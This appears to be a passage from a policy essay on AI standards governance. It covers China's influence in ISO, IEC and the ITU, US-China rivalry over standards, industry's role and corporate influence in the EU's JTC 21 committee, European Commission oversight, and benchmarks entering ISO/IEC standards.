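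China's position is stronger in the ITU, where governments are the members. China's industry ministry represents it there, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*, a Dutch study. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that the ITU's standards arm has weaker safeguards and attracts many poor Chinese proposals, and that some American companies have left as a result. China therefore holds a large share of its posts partly because others are absent. Many companies also ignore ITU standards, so controlling a committee there may give China little control of the market. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) also prefers ISO and IEC to the ITU for AI, but takes much of its criticism of the ITU from Sheehan and Feldgoise.

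On this evidence, China has gained a larger role in ISO and IEC, but nobody has shown that it controls their AI standards. The ITU figures are a warning about what can happen when others stop attending. Both American camps want more American engineers to take part, and Sheehan and Feldgoise also want funding for smaller companies and civil society groups to attend.

### Rival initiatives in 2026

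China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a unified system of standards for computing power and for standards on AI's energy and water use, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). On the day it announced the plan, China also proposed a global organization for AI cooperation. By the end of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish it.

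FCAI discussed these moves on 23 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the published briefing and summary, does not list Meltzer as an author. Participants noted that the new organization had no Western signatories and few African ones, and described it as more about optics than clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models. If so, China's influence may depend more on developers downloading its models than on governments signing agreements.

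American policy is less clear. Tews and Hogg welcomed the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which directed the State and Commerce departments to promote standards that reflect democratic values. Nine months later, Wong and Fedasiuk complained that the administration treated multilateral standards bodies as an obstacle to innovation and relied mainly on export controls. Tanner and colleagues report that a June 2026 executive order on early government access to advanced models gave NIST only a consultative role. The order sidelines the agency that coordinates federal participation in standards work, though it does not govern that work.

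The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Several FCAI participants feared that Pax Silica and China's new organization would together push countries to think in terms of two blocs.

They also heard that the United States and China may split over standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This could do more damage than a split over risk management, because a company can keep two sets of records, but agents that follow incompatible protocols may be unable to work together at all. Commercial pressure works against a split, since some firms already combine Chinese and American models.

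*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes different groups for different subjects, as an alternative to one global set of standards or two rival ones. Like-minded countries would agree on safety thresholds, the United States and China would work on plans for responding to incidents, and the widest possible membership would write standards for connecting systems. Under this division, protocols for agents, which connect systems, are among the last standards that governments should allow to split into rival versions.

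### Penalties without politics?

Kerry and colleagues ask governments to keep rivalry out of standards bodies because rivalry makes technically sound results less likely. Yet two of their recommendations are aimed mainly at China. They call on governments to penalize misconduct (recommendation 12) and suggest considering tying participation in bodies such as ISO and IEC to compliance with core WTO commitments (recommendation 13).

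Penalties are compatible with neutral standards bodies if they apply to conduct that the bodies' own rules forbid, whoever does it. Ordering delegates to vote for Huawei's proposal would qualify, as would a similar order from Washington. The standards body should judge the complaint before any government acts. "Self-serving" proposals are poor grounds for punishment because companies everywhere promote standards that suit their products. Stalling is hard to prove because a delegate who delays a draft may have found a real flaw.

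Even a penalty imposed for other reasons can harm standards work. When the first Trump administration put Huawei under export controls, it issued a temporary license that let American firms work with Huawei on 5G in certain standards bodies. According to Kerry, this discouraged American participation because it implied that standards work in general might need permission. The Biden administration later widened the permission, but some participants remained unsure.

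Making a seat in SC 42 depend on WTO compliance would bring into the committee the rivalry that Kerry and colleagues want to keep out. A Chinese engineer could be barred from commenting on a test for AI systems because of a dispute over steel subsidies, and China could demand the same scrutiny of American trade policy. Excluding China would also encourage it to develop separate standards.

A narrower link could work. Committees would stay open to China, but its trading partners would use trade law if China helped write an international standard and then imposed a different one on foreign products. That would address the fear of a closed Chinese market without using committee seats as leverage. The TBT Agreement already allows such complaints about goods, but not about AI services. China could also get its own national standard adopted by the ITU and then require it at home as an "international"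 one, a tactic Sheehan and Feldgoise describe. That would make a complaint harder to win.

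## Whether industry should lead

Kerry and colleagues object to China's system because the state directs it. They prefer industry-led standardization, in which companies and their experts propose and draft most standards and governments take part without directing the work. Companies therefore do much of the drafting of standards that will cover their own products.

### The case for companies

Companies do much of the research behind AI products and see how the products behave once customers use them. In the 2021 report, Kerry and colleagues begin by arguing that drafters need that experience to turn a principle such as reliability into something an engineer can measure. Companies are also working out how to supervise AI inside an organization, so management standards draw on their practice too.

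Kerry and colleagues also link influence over standards to success in building AI. They advise the forum's governments to first strengthen AI research and business at home, because a country without that capacity will struggle to lead. By the same reasoning, countries that use AI without building it will have little influence over standards.

The argument that industry should lead because of its knowledge is strongest for questions such as how two systems exchange data, and weaker for questions about how much error or bias people should tolerate. Kerry and colleagues partly account for this by asking academics, civil society and governments to contribute data and experience as well.

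### Standards without a committee

Companies can also set a de facto standard without going to a standards body, when enough people use a practice or technology that it becomes the norm. Suppose most developers learn to build models with one free toolkit. Employers look for people who know it, and other programmers write add-ons for it, so a newcomer who chooses a different toolkit gives up both advantages. Eventually the market "tips" and everyone else has to work with the popular choice.

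Kerry and colleagues give Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, two open-source toolkits for building AI, as examples of software that could spread this way. They expect ISO and IEC may later write such practices into formal standards. They also mention an IBM toolkit for detecting bias in models. Its designers had to decide what counts as bias, so if everyone adopted the toolkit, the designers would have answered a disputed social question before any national body voted.

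Outsiders have no right to comment on a de facto standard or vote against it. Kerry and colleagues therefore warn that if governments slow down the standards bodies by bringing their rivalries into them, companies will set standards on their own. They want companies to lead inside organizations that have rules on review and consensus. Their case is weaker if a few companies can dominate those organizations too.

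### Who else should take part

Recommendation 14 of the 2021 report calls for more funding so that academics and companies, including small firms, can take part in standards work. The funding would also pay for meetings in the forum's countries and in poorer ones. Kerry and colleagues expect wider participation to make standards more legitimate and speed up drafting. They point out that the Chinese government already pays for attendance at meetings held in China. They do not suggest an amount, and the recommendation does not mention consumer groups or trade unions, which represent many of the people whom AI may harm.

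Kerry, writing alone in 2024, goes further. He adopts NIST's description of AI as "socio-technical", meaning that its effects depend on people and institutions as well as code. AI standards therefore involve social choices, and he thinks standards bodies, which developed as industry organizations, must also act as stewards of the public interest. He argues that they should let the public read important AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, even though many bodies rely partly on revenue from selling standards, and that they should disclose more about who takes part and whose interests those people represent.

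Kerry thinks a lack of expertise and time keeps outsiders away more than fees do, so money for fees and travel would solve only part of the problem. He wants standards bodies to seek out affected groups and pass on their views. He also suggests that American bodies explore creating a new organization to speak for consumers, small firms and others, possibly with a vote on final standards. These proposals are Kerry's, not Meltzer's. Kerry still expects companies to supply most of the participants.

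### Who sits on the European committee

Critics think industry leadership lets regulated companies decide what counts as compliance. The danger is greatest in Europe, where companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law, so weakening the standard also weakens the law.

CEN-CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, does not publish a list of its members. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned the committee and adding others whom colleagues or conference pages described as members. They included 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies. American companies employed nearly a quarter of the corporate group. The report also examined the membership of three national committees, which help decide how their countries vote.

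| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Not given |

The JTC 21 count depends on people advertising their committee work. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias, but a consultant looking for clients may have more to gain from mentioning the committee than a civil servant does. The group also could not confirm everyone's membership.

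The European Commission has given two different accounts of the membership. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it put the membership at more than 200 and acknowledged that industry had a majority, which it considered natural for such technical work. In February 2026, it told the EU's ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 group had launched in March 2025.

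The results of CEN-CENELEC's survey are on an internal platform, so the public cannot check how many people replied, whether the "independents" include consultants, or whether companies have a majority. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux* (2026), say the committee has more than 1,000 experts, so the three totals probably count different groups.

Head counts also leave out much of how the committee works. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a large company can join several of them through its local offices. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for a European consumer organization, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had seen experts from one company, representing different countries, defend each other's comments. Four EU-funded groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment may attend but cannot vote. They still have some influence,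 and the small-business group, for example, leads the working group responsible for standards on risk and quality management.

Companies have also lost at least one important argument. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology firms pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also editing the European one. But JTC 21's experts found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act because it focuses on risks to the organization. The Commission agreed, and the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected companies of stalling, though Corporate Europe Observatory offers no direct proof.

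Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, and apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a conflict-of-interest rule would exclude companies that make AI, and their expertise. That is a good reason to let those companies take part, but a weak one for keeping their names secret, since a consultant could name a client and keep the seat. The case closed on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026).

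### How far governments should steer

Another answer to corporate influence is for elected governments to take more control. In *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the European Ombudsman noted that the drafters would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. According to *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, some commentators see a dilemma. The bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to decide such questions themselves, but if they wait for companies and civil society to agree, they may wait forever, because experts have not settled how to detect and reduce bias.

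The AI Act lets the Commission issue its own technical rules, called common specifications, in place of a harmonised standard. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have let it do so whenever it thought existing standards were insufficient, but EU legislators narrowed the power. As Kerry describes the near-final text that circulated in January 2024, the Commission may issue common specifications only if no standards body accepts its request, the standards are late, or they fail to meet the request or protect fundamental rights adequately. There must also be no cited standard already in place.

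CEN-CENELEC has missed two deadlines, so the Commission could probably have used this power for some requirements. The Commission told the ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so for now, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

The Commission has other ways to apply pressure, which Hennessy and Mügge identified from more than 50 documents and ten off-the-record interviews. Under a 2022 change to EU law, only national standards bodies can take decisions on standards the Commission requests. The change was aimed largely at ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body in which companies vote directly. The Commission also gave ETSI only a secondary role in the request for AI standards, and ETSI changed its rules. The Commission will assess the final texts of the AI standards itself, a job it usually gives to outside consultants.

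Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They cannot vote, but they advise on the law and comment on drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including with the level of technical detail. The committee has good reason to listen, because it knows the Commission can refuse to cite its text.

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC assigned a small group to finish six badly delayed drafts before the usual working groups saw them again. Some national bodies, including the American one, expressed concern. Hennessy and Mügge call the step unprecedented and say the Commission went well beyond its role if it pressed for it, though they do not establish that it did. They also warn that heavy interference could damage trust in European standards, even if it brings the texts closer to the law.

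Kerry had made a similar argument in 2024. He accepts that the influence of large companies is a reasonable concern, but thinks the Commission's standards strategy could move too far toward China's state-driven approach. If officials can replace a text they dislike, they gain great power over what experts write, and standards may reflect politics more than research. Shutting out foreign companies would also deprive Europe of expertise in AI, a field where its own firms lag. Kerry would rather add participants than remove them, and he wants common specifications to remain rare.

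His comparison with China needs qualifying, because the European Parliament and member states can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission has so far held back from writing its own AI specifications. Kerry's remedy also depends on steady funding. The Commission gives the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part. ETUC has no vote on any European standard, while a large company can spread its staff across several national committees. Kerry suggests letting such groups vote in American standards bodies, which would give them more power than they have in Europe.

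### How a benchmark enters a standard

The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI is a recent example of outside technical work entering a formal standard. MLCommons, a nonprofit engineering consortium, develops benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing AI systems. It says two standards in the series, 42119-2 on testing and 42119-3 on verification and validation, now cite its benchmarks as examples of standardized testing methods. Its staff and members contribute to SC 42's technical work, and it says "standards are made by those in the room" when inviting others to join.

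Citing a test as an example does not oblige anyone to use it, but it can steer a company that has to choose one. If enough companies choose it, the formal standard will have helped make the test a de facto standard. MLCommons points out that its tests are open, so a start-up can use them without paying a license fee. It is also helping to write 42119-8, which deals with what makes a good benchmark. The consortium knows the subject well, but it has an interest in criteria that its own tests would meet.

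MLCommons does not say who checked the benchmarks for SC 42, or whether anyone objected or proposed alternatives. Under ISO and IEC rules, an expert could have objected in the working group, and a national body could have commented or voted against the text. Outsiders would normally have had to go through a national body. Hennessy and Mügge report that some ISO and IEC committees have refused to admit ETUC and the European groups for small business and the environment, though they do not say whether SC 42 was one of them. In Europe, anyone in a CEN-CENELEC member country may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but this helps only people who hear about the draft and understand it.

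### Who funds Brookings and CEPS

Technology companies also give money to the two institutions behind the forum. In the 2021 report, Brookings listed Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce among its donors, along with the US State Department, the National Science Foundation and the World Bank. Facebook, Google and Microsoft were donor members of CEPS. IBM and google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the Brookings program behind Meltzer's 2023 paper. Kerry's 2024 paper names only the National Science Foundation as a Brookings donor and lists the same three companies for CEPS.

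Both institutions say they are committed to independence, and the 2021 report states that no donation influenced its findings. Brookings adds that the conclusions in its publications belong to their authors alone. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft also had employees among the JTC 21 members whom Corporate Europe Observatory identified.
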